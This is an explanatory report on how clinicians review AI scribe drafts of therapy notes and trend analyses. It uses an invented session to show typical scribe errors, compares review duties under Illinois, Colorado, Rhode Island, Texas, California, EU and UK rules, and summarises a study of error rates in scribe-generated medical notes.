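# Human Review of AI-Generated Therapy Notes and Client Data Analysis

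## How AI drafts a therapy note and where the clinician signs

Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, a law of August 2025, restricts the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in psychotherapy. Therapists may use AI to prepare client records and, "subject to review by a licensed professional", to analyse client data. The Act lists ten kinds of licensed professional but does not define review. It does not specify what to compare the software's output with, how closely to compare them, or what would show afterwards that the comparison took place.

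Most of that output comes from AI scribes, programs that record a clinical conversation and soon afterwards produce a draft note. The therapist signs off by accepting the draft into the client's record under their own name. This makes the therapist answerable for the whole note, including sentences the program wrote.

### From the session to the record

The client's consent comes before any recording. Illinois requires written consent when a therapist uses AI on a recorded or transcribed session, but practice varies across the United States. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists' *Artificial Intelligence in Psychological Practice* (2025) gives results from 528 people, mostly licensed psychologists. Of those who used AI, 40.9% said they obtained informed consent before using it with patient data, 26.8% said they did not, and the rest said it depended. Molly Quinn, an Arkansas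 librarian interviewed in NPR's *Therapists are using AI to take notes*, had asked her therapist for time to research the tool. Halfway through the same session, she realised an iPad was already recording, and she has since found another therapist.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review that draws mostly on general medicine, describes the technical steps that follow. A microphone in a phone, tablet or laptop picks up the sound in the room, and the device converts it to numbers by measuring the signal thousands of times a second. Some products store the recording, while others process the sound as it arrives. Speech-recognition software then converts the sound to text based on probability. When two people talk at once or someone mumbles, several wordings may fit the audio, and the software selects one. The system then groups speech that seems to come from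 the same voice and labels each voice as client or therapist. If a label is wrong, the transcript attributes the words to the wrong person, so a therapist's question can appear as a client's statement.

The transcript then goes to a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, along with instructions about the note's format. The model writes the draft a fragment at a time, predicting a likely continuation from the transcript, the instructions and patterns learned from a large amount of other text. Because of those patterns, the draft is new text rather than a set of extracts, and it can include a sentence because notes of that kind usually have one like it.

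The template also shapes what the draft covers. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (Bokhari, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation in Dubai in which eight psychiatrists chose a psychiatric template before each consultation with an actor. If a psychiatrist skipped part of the assessment, such as the patient's forensic history, the draft included a note saying so. The psychiatrists liked this, and one estimated that the machine did 90% of the work and editing was the other 10%.

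People look at the material at only a few points along the way.

| Step | What it produces | Who sees or hears it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consent | An agreement to record and to use AI | Client and therapist |
| Recording | Digital audio | Usually nobody |
| Transcription | The spoken words as text | Nobody, unless the product shows the transcript and the therapist opens it |
| Separation of speakers | Each utterance with a label | As for transcription |
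| Summarising | Text in the shape of the template | Nobody |
| Draft | A note on the screen | Therapist |
| Edit | A changed draft, or the same one | Therapist, and sometimes the vendor |
| Sign-off | A signed note | Therapist |
| Entry and later use | Part of the permanent record | Other clinicians, insurers, courts, the client |

The process can run from recording to draft without anybody checking it, and each program works only from the previous program's output. If the software mishears a word in minute twelve, the therapist receives the error in a grammatical sentence. The table's entry for the vendor is based on Abridge, which supplies scribe software to the health system Kaiser Permanente. A company director said that Abridge monitors clinicians' edits and star ratings after it deploys a model (HealthDay, 2026).

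After sign-off, another clinician reads the note before taking over the client, an insurer reads it when deciding on payment, a court may obtain it by subpoena, and the client can usually ask for a copy. Of these readers, only the client was at the session. Few of them will have the audio or transcript to compare with the note, and one vendor, Berries, tells customers that it deletes the audio immediately.

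### One session and its draft

An invented example shows how a note differs from the session it records. K., aged 41, is in her seventh weekly session after a separation.

> The therapist asks K. how she has been sleeping. "Better," K. says. "I slept through four nights this week. No, three, Sunday was bad." The therapist asks whether she is taking the sertraline. "Most days." The therapist reminds her that a month ago she had thoughts that her family would be better off without her, and asks whether those have come back. K. looks at the floor for a while. "Not like before. Sunday, a bit. I wouldn't do anything." The therapist asks whether she had been drinking on Sunday. "No. My sister was, she'd come over." They talk about what makes Sundays hard, and agree that K. will keep a sleep diary and ring a friend on Sunday afternoons.

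The scribe has a template with the headings Data, Assessment and Plan, a common layout for therapy notes, and produces this draft:

> **Data:** Client reports improved sleep, with four full nights this week. Taking sertraline as prescribed. Denies suicidal ideation. Reports drinking on Sunday with her sister. Therapist explored triggers for low mood and led client in a grounding exercise.
>
> **Assessment:** Depressive symptoms improving. Client is engaged and making progress toward treatment goals.
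>
> **Plan:** Client will keep a sleep diary and call a friend on Sunday afternoons.

This would pass as the work of a competent, slightly rushed therapist. Its worst line is "Denies suicidal ideation", because K. had just told the therapist that the thoughts came back a bit on Sunday. Scribes routinely replace everyday speech with clinical terms. When one of the psychiatrists in Dubai asked a patient about hearing voices, the draft read "denied auditory hallucinations", which the psychiatrist thought was a very good rendering. Bokhari and colleagues were more wary, because the clinical term can imply an assessment that the clinician never made in that form. K.'s answer was neither a yes nor a no, which the stock phrase cannot convey.

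The draft omits her long look at the floor simply because she was silent and there were no words to transcribe. The software may have made the drinking error by attributing either the therapist's question or the sister's wine to K., and nobody could tell which from the draft alone. The draft also gets the count of nights, the tablets and the grounding exercise wrong.

### The kinds of clinical record

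K.'s draft is a progress note, the short entry that a therapist makes after each session to record what happened, how the client is doing and what comes next. AI scribes for therapists produce progress notes most often, but many also draft other documents. An intake evaluation, written at the start of treatment, is much longer and covers the client's history, present problems, risks and usually a diagnosis. Later notes draw on it, so a wrong statement about a past hospital stay can stay in a client's record for years. A treatment plan sets out goals and the methods for reaching them. It contains more judgement than reporting, so less of it can be checked against a transcript, which will show whether K. mentioned her sleep but not whether sleep should be the first goal.

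The US health privacy rule, issued under HIPAA, defines "psychotherapy notes" more narrowly than the name suggests. They are notes in which a mental health professional documents or analyses the conversation in a counselling session and which the professional keeps separate from the rest of the record. The definition excludes medication details, session times, the type and frequency of treatment, test results, and any summary of diagnosis, symptoms, treatment plan or progress. US law protects psychotherapy notes more strictly than the rest of the record.

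An AI draft filed in the client's chart is part of the ordinary record, however intimate its content, because what matters is whether the notes are kept separate. A therapist writing by hand tends to sort the material while writing, and might put a detail such as a sister's drinking in a private notebook or leave it out. An AI scribe starts from the entire conversation, so whoever reviews the draft also has to do the sorting.

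### Trend analysis

Several products also analyze data from multiple sessions. *New Survey*, a press release from the vendor Mentalyc, advertises "progress tracking" alongside progress notes and treatment plans. This kind of trend analysis reports patterns in questionnaire scores, notes or transcripts over time.

For example, K. might fill in the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression scale scored from 0 to 27, before each session, with scores of 18, 17, 17, 14, 13, 11 and 10. The software plots them and adds a sentence: "Depressive symptoms have declined steadily since session 3, with no suicidal ideation reported since then." Her scores show the decline, but the claim about suicidal ideation comes from the signed notes. If the therapist signed the draft for session seven without correcting it, the software has now repeated its own error as a finding about a month of treatment.

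The same software might also sort a therapist's thirty clients by change in score and flag the five who have not improved after eight sessions. The therapist could then bring those five to supervision or rethink their treatment. This list is harder to check than a note. A therapist who reads K.'s draft an hour after the session can compare it with what they remember, but nobody remembers thirty clients over eight sessions well enough to notice if the software missed a sixth.

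### How many therapists use these tools, and for what

Most surveys measure AI use in general, so their headline figures are a poor guide to note-taking. WRVO (2025), a public radio station, reported a survey in which 56% of psychologists had used AI tools in their work, up from 29% a year earlier. The National Register of Health Service Psychologists found that 56.9% of its respondents had used AI in the previous six months, but only 93 of those 294 users wrote session or progress notes with it, or about 18% of all respondents. The share was similar among psychiatrists in the American Psychiatric Association's *How AI is Being Used in Psychiatry* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 members in the United States and Canada. It found that 20% used AI for clinical note-taking, a figure that the association corrected in June 2026.

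So roughly one in five is a fair estimate for these two professions in early 2026. It may not hold for the social workers and counsellors who provide much American therapy. The psychologists in the National Register sample also averaged 55 years old and were mostly in private practice. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) found that more than 80% of physicians use some form of AI professionally. *Generative AI Adoption Among Swedish Psychologists and Psychology Master’s Students* (Vernmark and Andersson, 2026) found 30.5% using generative AI at work daily or weekly, most often to look things up.

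Not all AI-drafted notes come from purpose-built scribes. A researcher interviewed in ICT&Health's *Half of psychotherapists use chatbots not built for therapy* described a survey of mental health clinicians in which 85% of the AI users had used ChatGPT, and treatment planning was a more common purpose than paperwork. In the National Register data, 93 people wrote notes with AI, but only 39 said they had entered protected health information, for which the survey's examples were names, diagnoses and notes. Some therapists may type in only brief points without identifying details, and others probably don't think of a recording as something they "entered".

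Vendors market these tools as a way to save time. NPR found prices of $19 to $99 a month and spoke to Kym Tolson, a therapist who now spends about two minutes per client on documentation instead of 15 to 20. Upheal (2026), a vendor, surveyed 996 of its own users, and 88% reported less burnout. Both waves of the survey went to active users, so they missed therapists who had given up on the product, though the company argues that getting the same result twice makes self-selection an unlikely explanation. Psychologists in the National Register survey reported a more modest gain from AI of all kinds, with a median of two hours saved a week and a mean of 3.89. Some clinicians lose time overall. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, told reporters that the software misses emotional tone and that correcting its notes takes time he needs for other things, according to HealthDay.

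### Reading, editing, approving and signing

In the National Register survey, 96.6% of AI users said that they "review or edit" AI-generated content before official use. This figure offers limited reassurance because the phrase covers several activities, and a user can do one without the others.

A therapist who reads K.'s draft will catch a garbled sentence or another client's name, but they will notice that the Sunday thoughts are missing only if they remember them, because nothing in the draft mentions them. Software can log edits, but the log doesn't show whether the therapist reviewed the draft carefully. They can tidy the Assessment paragraph and leave "Denies suicidal ideation" in place, and a draft that happens to be right needs no edits. Approving is a decision that the document is fit for its purpose, made by someone who could have rejected it. The Illinois legislators evidently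 distinguished approval from review, since they asked for "review and approval" of AI-generated treatment plans and only for "review" of trend analyses.

The clinician signs the note with one click, which attaches a name and date and moves the note into the record. Kuhn points out that clinicians remain responsible for what they sign, however the text was produced. The signature does not show whether the clinician read the note first.

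Useful review means checking the draft against the source, the existing record or the therapist's own knowledge, with the power to change or reject it. A therapist can read, edit and sign a note without doing that. Tolson reviews every note and warns colleagues that the software hallucinates, so they must "double- and triple-check". But the transcript of a fifty-minute session runs to perhaps 6,000 words and would take around 25 minutes to read. In two minutes, a therapist can read a one-page note and compare it with memory. That may well be enough after an uneventful session. After K.'s session, it depends on whether the therapist still remembers "Sunday, a bit".

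## What the law requires of the reviewing professional

If K.'s therapist practises in Illinois, the phrase "subject to review by a licensed professional" applies to trend analysis, not to her note. What the therapist must do with the draft depends on the exact wording of other parts of the Act.

### Notes, trends and treatment plans in Illinois

The Illinois General Assembly sorted the permitted uses of AI into two groups. "Administrative support" covers tasks such as scheduling and billing. "Supplementary support" covers client records, "including therapy notes"; the analysis of "anonymized" data to track progress or identify trends; and the search for outside resources and referrals. The Act makes only the data analysis conditional on review, and it does not define "anonymized".

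The omission appears deliberate. The bill that the Illinois General Assembly received in January 2025 already applied the review condition only to the analysis. Legislators then revised much of the text, splitting a single list of permitted tasks into two and adding a consent rule for recorded sessions, but they never added a review clause for notes.

Notes fall instead under a general condition on every permitted use of AI: the licensed professional "maintains full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use". The Act doesn't require therapists to read a note before signing it. A therapist who signs an accurate draft without reading it would break a duty to review, but under a duty of responsibility has no error to answer for. A therapist who reads K.'s draft twice and still misses "Taking sertraline as prescribed" would meet a duty to review, but is still responsible for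 the false note. Most therapists who expect to answer for a note will want to read it, and legislators may have counted on that.

The rule for treatment plans is stricter. A licensed professional may not allow AI to generate therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans "without review and approval by the licensed professional".

An ordinary progress note can come under this rule too. K. and her therapist agreed on the sleep diary and the Sunday phone call during the session, so the scribe only recorded them. If the scribe had added "practise grounding exercises daily", which nobody suggested, it would arguably have generated a therapeutic recommendation, and the therapist would have had to approve it. The therapist can't tell a recorded plan from an invented one without reading the Plan and comparing it with the session. So even in Illinois, where the law has no review clause for notes,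 leaving the Plan unread would be unwise.

### "A" or "the", "review" or "approval"

A trend analysis may be reviewed by "a licensed professional", which on its face means anyone who holds one of the relevant Illinois licences. A group practice could have one senior counsellor check the trend reports for every client, and a software vendor could perhaps hire an Illinois social worker to do it. Either reviewer could confirm that the program had plotted K.'s scores correctly, but would not have been in the room when she looked at the floor, and would have no reason to doubt the sentence "no suicidal ideation reported since then".

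Treatment plans need the approval of "the licensed professional", which refers back to the person using the AI, normally the client's own therapist. The difference makes sense because reviewing a treatment plan requires knowing the client, while reviewing a chart of thirty clients' scores might not.

I wouldn't put much weight on one article, though.

Even the bill's drafters did not distinguish consistently between "a" and "the" licensed professional. For treatment plans, the synopsis of the January 2025 version uses "a licensed professional", while the bill's text uses "the". A court would follow the enacted wording, but the distinction would be a weak basis for giving trend reports to a professional who doesn't know the client.

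The gap between "review" and "approval" is wider, because review can end without a decision. A therapist who looks at a trend report, has doubts about it and moves on to the next client has still reviewed it. They also differ in timing. A ban on generating plans "without review and approval" only makes sense if approval comes before anyone uses the plan. "Subject to review" sets no deadline, so a therapist might look over the trend reports once a quarter, after already acting on several of them.

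### Psychiatrists fall outside the definition

The Act's list of licensed professionals ends with a catch-all for anyone else the state authorises to provide therapy, "except for a physician". That exception includes psychiatrists, who are physicians. The January 2025 version listed "a licensed physician", so legislators removed physicians before the bill passed.

Taken literally, the exclusion would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy in Illinois at all, because another section of the Act allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. Legislators surely didn't intend this, and more likely meant to leave physicians to the separate rules on medical practice. On that reading, a psychiatrist can use a scribe without meeting the Act's conditions.

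The exclusion also affects who can review. In a clinic where a psychiatrist leads a team of counsellors, the psychiatrist is not "a licensed professional" and so can't do the review that a trend analysis needs, although a licensed music therapist can.

### The Illinois penalty

The maximum civil penalty is $10,000 per violation. The Department of Financial and Professional Regulation sets the amount after a hearing, based on the degree of harm and the circumstances. The offender then has 60 days to pay. The department can fine companies as well as individuals, and it can investigate on suspicion alone.

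The Act doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a therapist puts thirty AI-written treatment plans into use without approving them, the maximum penalty is $10,000 if the department treats the practice as one violation, or $300,000 if it counts each plan separately. For notes, it's hard to say what the violation would be, because a therapist who signs an unread draft has arguably kept full responsibility for it by signing. The department does not appear to have published any penalty for a failure to review AI output, so it's unclear how it would treat such a case.

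### Colorado's duty to review "any outputs"

Colorado makes therapists responsible for reviewing AI-generated notes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* (2026), usually cited as HB 26-1195, allows a therapist to use AI for administrative or supplementary support only while maintaining "responsibility for reviewing any outputs". Client records and therapy notes count as supplementary support, as they do in Illinois. The duty also covers appointment reminders and insurance claims, which count as administrative support.

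The law applies to registered and certified practitioners and to anyone else legally allowed to provide psychotherapy in the state, a wider group than Illinois's law covers. It doesn't limit trend analysis to anonymised data. Treatment plans again need "review and approval" by the person using the AI. A therapist who breaks the rules faces discipline from their licensing board, which can threaten a career in a way a fine may not.

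Under the act, therapists keep "responsibility for" reviewing AI output. This wording is less clear than a requirement to review every output, and it might allow a therapist to have an assistant do the reading and answer for the result. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review (2026) describes the duty as covering all AI output but doesn't specify who must read it. Sullivan (2026), in *Behavioral Health Law Ledger*, advises practices to have a licensed clinician review and approve clinical content such as scribe drafts. This is sound advice, and stricter than the act, which requires approval only for recommendations and plans.

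*Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026), the Colorado General Assembly's official page for the bill, lists the act's effective date as 12 August 2026. The act's final section delays it until ninety days after the legislative session. Sullivan instead gives 3 June, the day the governor signed the act.

Under an exemption near the end of the law, the rules for therapists do not apply to someone who uses a technology that provides services such as "therapeutic session summaries" or "progress tracking", as long as it doesn't diagnose or treat mental health disorders and clearly discloses that it is not a substitute for clinical care. A scribe vendor could argue that its product qualifies because it summarises sessions, does not treat anyone and carries the disclosure. If that argument succeeded, neither the duty to review nor the rule on written consent would apply.

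The exemption seems better read as not covering scribes. The exempt technologies also include guided meditation, journaling and breathing exercises, and the list ends with "other wellness tools", which suggests that legislators had apps for clients in mind. If the exemption covered scribes, the act's express rule on therapy notes would have little effect. But therapists can't be sure of this reading until a licensing board or a court adopts it.

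### Accuracy in Rhode Island, medical standards in Texas

Rhode Island's Use of Artificial Intelligence by Healthcare Providers Notification Act requires providers and facilities to tell patients when they use AI to help document a visit, and to review the resulting documentation for accuracy. According to Mondaq (2026), no other state had passed a law specifically about ambient scribes, which listen in the background. The act covers physicians, nurses, dentists and any other health professional licensed by the state's health director.

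With "accuracy," the reviewer at least knows what to look for. Senator Pamela Lauria, a sponsor of the bill and a nurse practitioner, said in Providence Business News' *Legislators OK bill to disclose AI use in healthcare visits* that accuracy matters because it supports continuity of care and correct billing, and protects against legal action. The standard works well for parts of K.'s draft, where "Four full nights" and "Denies suicidal ideation" are both inaccurate.

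The accuracy requirement fits less well if the scribe leaves something out. Suppose the draft omitted the client's suicidal thoughts but every sentence in it was true. A reviewer checking each sentence for accuracy would approve it, and the next clinician would never learn what happened on Sunday. Such an omission arguably makes the whole note inaccurate, and a careful clinician would agree, but the law doesn't mention completeness.

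The law also sets no deadline, so "after the visit" could mean before sign-off or a month later. Mondaq reports that the law has no enforcement mechanism and no stated penalty. Mondaq and Nixon Peabody's *Rhode Island joins the wave of states regulating AI in healthcare* (2026) give its start date as 22 June 2026, but Data Protection Report's *Rhode Island’s new AI and healthcare privacy law* (2026) gives 16 June.

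A separate Rhode Island mental health law that took effect that June bars therapists, with limited exceptions, from using AI to determine therapeutic recommendations or treatment plans. An Illinois therapist can adopt an AI-written plan after approving it, but a Rhode Island therapist may have to write the plan and use the scribe only to record it.

Texas's SB 1188, a 2025 law on electronic health records, lets practitioners use AI for diagnostic purposes, including treatment recommendations, if they review all records created with AI in line with the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records. This gives reviewers an existing set of rules to follow, which is more than Illinois or Colorado offers. However, the standards suit therapists poorly because the board regulates physicians, while a different state body licenses psychologists, counsellors and social workers. The review requirement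 is also in a section on diagnostic use, so it may not cover a scribe that only writes up what the client said. It is much more likely to cover a scribe that proposes a diagnosis at the end of an intake evaluation.

The rules vary by state. A second article in the National Law Review (2026), on psychotherapy laws across the country, reports that Nevada generally bars therapists from using AI beyond administrative tasks, while Maine, like Colorado, allows AI-written treatment plans that a clinician has reviewed and approved. A therapist who sees clients by video in several states could therefore be allowed to use the same software with some clients but not others.

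### California's vetoed bill

California nearly joined them. SB 903 passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and later cleared the Assembly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026. Much of the argument over the bill was about how often a clinician should have to approve what software does.

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 903* (2026) reproduces, followed Illinois in listing notes as supplementary support without a review clause. It required a licensed professional to review trend analysis. A longer list of uses needed "review and approval by a licensed professional", including therapeutic decisions, diagnoses, treatment plans, and triage or screening (judging how urgently someone needs therapy and what level of care would suit them). The bill defined licensed professionals to include psychiatrists, supervised associates and trainees.

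An earlier draft had banned several of these uses. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, records that the bill's author agreed to replace the bans with review and approval. The same change replaced "the licensed professional" with "a licensed professional" for treatment plans. A clinic could then have sent a plan to any qualified colleague for approval, which is easier to organise, but the reviewer may never have met the client.

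Opponents still thought the bill was too strict. TechNet, which represents technology companies, told the Los Angeles Times (*As AI 'therapists' dish out advice*, 2026) that the bill put a "clinician bottleneck" in front of intake and screening tools when every county in California was short of behavioural health workers. The state's hospital and medical associations argued that licensing law already prohibited AI from practising psychotherapy, and that the bill would restrict tools for directing patients to the right care. In his veto message, quoted by the National Law Review, Newsom objected to "requiring routine screening determinations to receive direct approval".

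The National Law Review also describes a broader complaint, that clinicians would have had to keep reviewing and signing off on AI activity even when it was routine. In their letter in the committee's analysis, the hospital and medical associations make a narrower objection to limits on screening and scheduling tools, and don't mention sign-off.

Supporters argued that screening requires clinical judgement. The California Psychological Association and the California Association of Marriage and Family Therapists, two of the bill's sponsors, wrote that the bill did not prohibit AI but ensured "a human in the loop". They argued that software can't reliably detect a crisis or the subtle cues that clinicians train to notice. In a press release from Senator Padilla's office, Kaiser Permanente therapist Ilana Marcucci-Morris said that AI in her workplace had already recommended the wrong type of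 treatment for patients.

The final text also addressed part of the objection. Software could schedule appointments, give out a standard questionnaire, score it and send the result to a clinician without prior approval. It could not use the score to decide how urgent a case was. Under the bill, a program could have added up K.'s PHQ-9 answers and passed on the total of 18, but a clinician would have had to approve putting her on a six-week waiting list. That decision is "routine" only if the program has correctly ruled out anything unusual, so the supporters had the stronger argument on this point. The opponents were right that clinician time is scarce, and a hurried approval would have done little to protect K.

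The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the board's position as "support if amended". Senator Steve Padilla, the bill's author, has said he will reintroduce it in the session that begins in December 2026.

California Governor Newsom signed AB 1979, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), health facilities, clinics and physicians must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that a licensed provider exercises independent clinical judgement whenever certain AI output informs a patient's care. The law covers AI that produces a prediction, recommendation or analysis to aid decisions about diagnosis, treatment or the timing of care. An AI-generated list of clients who are not improving could easily qualify, but a plain session note probably doesn't unless the AI scribe adds a recommendation.

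Newsom also vetoed AB 2575, which would have barred employers from retaliating against workers for relying on a clinical AI system or for declining to. He objected that the bill's test for retaliation was impractical and that the state's labour commissioner lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The bill bears on review because review includes the power to reject the AI's output, and a therapist who fears for their job is less free to do so.

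### What counts as meaningful involvement in Europe

European data protection law specifies more fully what a human reviewer must contribute. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation might try to avoid this restriction by having an employee click "approve" on each decision, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 require human involvement to be more than a "token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The organisation should also record, in its assessment of privacy risks, how far humans are involved and at what stage.

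Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. In its guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, asks reviewers to weigh up and interpret a system's recommendation and consider other factors, rather than routinely apply the recommendation.

By this standard, a therapist who signs K.'s draft unread has contributed nothing, and one who reads it but cannot change it has contributed very little. But the standard applies to decisions, and a progress note is a description. Writing "Denies suicidal ideation" in a note is not a decision about K., even if someone later makes one because of that sentence. These rules on automated decisions therefore don't usually cover note-taking. The GDPR's general duty to keep personal data accurate does cover it, and a client can ask for a false statement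 to be corrected, but that duty does not prescribe how anyone should review a draft.

Trend analysis is closer to automated decision-making. A human still makes the decision if a therapist takes the list of five clients to supervision and thinks about each one before deciding what to do, but software makes it if the clinic's system automatically ends treatment for anyone whose score has stalled. A clinic where a manager confirms whatever the list suggests falls between the two. In the SCHUFA case of 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A court could apply the same reasoning to a clinic that relies that heavily on a progress score.

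Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it or using one's own judgement. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Once these provisions apply, a clinic would be in breach if it assigned oversight to an untrained receptionist or to a therapist with no power to reject the output.

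Most scribes will probably fall outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, because a tool that only transcribes and summarises is not automatically high-risk. A scribe can be high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, as software that informs diagnosis or treatment often does under EU rules, or if it has a use listed in the Act, such as emergency triage. Adding a suicide-risk score to the notes may therefore move the whole product into a stricter category. The AI Act doesn't cover England. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, products that summarise with generative AI are likely to be medical devices, and clinicians are expected to check the output. That guidance is written for health and care services and has less authority over a therapist in private practice.

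### Nobody vets the scribe first

American therapists have no official test of scribe software to guide them. Raj Ratwani, who studies how people interact with technology at MedStar Health, told HealthDay in May 2026 that "there is currently no safeguard in place" to vet the software at the federal level. A therapist choosing between two products has to rely on vendors' claims, other users' opinions and whatever independent studies exist.

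The federal office that regulates electronic health records has proposed dropping the requirement that developers of record systems test their products on the clinicians who would use them. It would also drop a requirement concerning "model cards", which let clinicians look up how a developer built and tested an AI tool. Public comment closed in February 2026, and the rules were still proposals in May.

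The administration argues that fewer requirements will bring more innovation and competition, and officials point out that few clinicians used the model cards. Abridge, the scribe vendor, broadly supports the proposal. The American Hospital Association wants to keep the cards because hospitals already struggle to find out how AI tools work. Low use is a fair criticism of the cards as a safeguard, though they were only a year old. The testing requirement matters more for review. A developer who watches clinicians use a product can notice that they scroll past the Assessment paragraph or can't find the transcript. Leigh Burchell of Altera Digital Health, which makes record systems, thinks companies would still have to do the tests but would no longer have to report the results, so clinicians wouldn't be able to see them.

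### What professional codes ask

Professional codes cover part of what the statutes leave out about notes, and most of the relevant rules are older than AI scribes. Under the National Association of Social Workers' code of ethics, social workers should take reasonable steps to ensure that records are accurate and reflect the services they provided. The American Counseling Association's code similarly requires documentation to accurately reflect the client's progress and the services provided. Both rules apply no matter who or what wrote the first draft. K.'s note included a grounding exercise that the therapist never led. A social worker who signed that note without taking reasonable steps to check the line would not meet the social work code's standard, even in a state with no law on AI.

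The American Psychological Association's ethics code comes closest to addressing trend analysis in its rule on test scoring. Psychologists may use automated services to score and interpret tests, but they remain responsible for how they apply and interpret the results. They should also choose services based on evidence that the program is valid. The state laws on review don't require this judgement about the tool before anyone relies on its output. A psychologist who carefully reads every trend report from a program with no evidence of validity would satisfy Illinois law but not, by analogy, the ethics code.

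In 2025, the association also published guidance on AI for psychologists who provide health services. The association asks them to evaluate AI-generated content critically, check its accuracy, and use AI to support their judgement while making the final decision themselves. Although such guidance is not a statute, licensing boards often draw on professional standards when they judge complaints.

None of these codes specifies how to review a draft. A psychologist could follow the guidance by comparing every sentence with the transcript, or by reading the draft once with the session fresh in mind. The state laws on therapy and scribes also don't require a separate record that a review took place.

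| Rule | Who must review | What | When | Standard | Proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illinois: notes | No reviewer named; the therapist keeps full responsibility | Therapy notes | Not stated | Not stated | None stated |
| Illinois: trends | Any Illinois-licensed professional except a physician | Analysis of progress or trends | Not stated | "Review" | None stated |
| Illinois: plans | The professional using the AI | Treatment plans and therapeutic recommendations | Before use | "Review and approval" | None stated |
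| Colorado HB 26-1195 | The practitioner using the AI keeps responsibility for review | Any output, including notes | Before use for plans; otherwise not stated | Approval for plans; otherwise "reviewing" | None stated |
| Rhode Island scribe law | The provider or facility | AI-generated visit documentation | After the visit | Accuracy | None stated |
| Texas SB 1188 | The practitioner using AI for diagnostic purposes | Records created with AI | Not stated | Texas Medical Board's record standards | Whatever those standards require |
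| California AB 1979, from January 2027 | A licensed provider | AI output that informs clinical decisions | When it informs care | Independent clinical judgement | In practice, evidence of "reasonable steps" |
| EU and UK data protection rules | Someone with authority and competence to change the decision | Significant decisions about a person; rarely notes | Before the decision is final | Meaningful involvement | EU guidelines ask for a record of the human role |
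| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Trained people whom the user organisation appoints | High-risk systems; few plain scribes | During use | Ability to understand, override and stop the system | System logs |
| US professional codes | The clinician | Client records and test interpretations | Not stated | Accurate records; responsible interpretation | None beyond the record itself |

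## The errors a reviewer has to find

Rhode Island asks reviewers to check AI-generated notes for accuracy, and K.'s draft fails that check in six different ways.

| Kind of error | What happened in the session | What the draft has |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invented content | Nobody did a grounding exercise | "led client in a grounding exercise" |
| Altered content | K. takes her sertraline "most days" | "Taking sertraline as prescribed" |
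| Wrong speaker or person | K.'s sister was drinking on Sunday | "Reports drinking on Sunday with her sister" |
| Hardened uncertainty | "Not like before. Sunday, a bit." | "Denies suicidal ideation" |
| Retracted statement recorded as fact | "I slept through four nights this week. No, three" | "four full nights this week" |
| Omission | "I wouldn't do anything." | Nothing |

Every error here except the omission puts a false statement in the note, so a therapist reading the draft at least has a sentence to check. Retracted statements cause a different problem because the words are in the source. A therapist who searched the transcript for "four nights" would find K. saying it and might not read on to the retraction.

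The categories overlap. "Denies suicidal ideation" records a hedged answer as a flat denial and leaves out what happened on Sunday. One researcher might count that as one error and another as two, which is a small part of why published error rates differ so much.

### A count of errors in 565 notes

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran the same 142 medical consultations through three commercial scribes and checked the 565 resulting notes for errors. They captured most of the notes in August 2026 and the rest in June. None of the consultations was a therapy session. The set comprised 57 recorded British primary care consultations with actors as patients, 45 simulated American clinic visits, and 40 scenarios that the researchers wrote.

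The researchers work at Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI, so they have a commercial interest in persuading readers that scribes need evaluating. But they didn't test any of their own products, and they published their instructions to the AI models and all the errors they found.

AI models did almost all of the checking. Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times, eleven times looking for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It flagged 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then each compared these with the full note and transcript, under instructions to reject any that they could defensibly reject. A third model settled disagreements. Only 618 findings remained, and many were repeats. One way of grouping them gives about 265 distinct errors.

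At least one of these findings appeared in 177 notes, or 31.3%. The rate was 21% for one product and just over 40% for the other two, but the researchers decline to rank them, partly because one product received transcripts and the others received audio. Errors were also much more common in notes from the British recordings (43.4%) than in notes from the scenarios that the researchers wrote (18.3% or less). The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of consultations they chose, and the rate for therapy sessions could be very different.

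The largest cluster, 111 findings, concerned allergies and medication. One draft halved a dose of paracetamol, and another listed nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for cramps. The next cluster, 93 findings, consisted of invented names and sexes. A patient who introduced himself as John Smith became "a 32-year-old woman", and one whose name was inaudible became "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy.

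A scribe connected to the client's record should invent fewer identities, since the record supplies the name. It may also be less likely to turn a phrase like "yesterday" into a calendar date, as happened in 44 findings. Excluding invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

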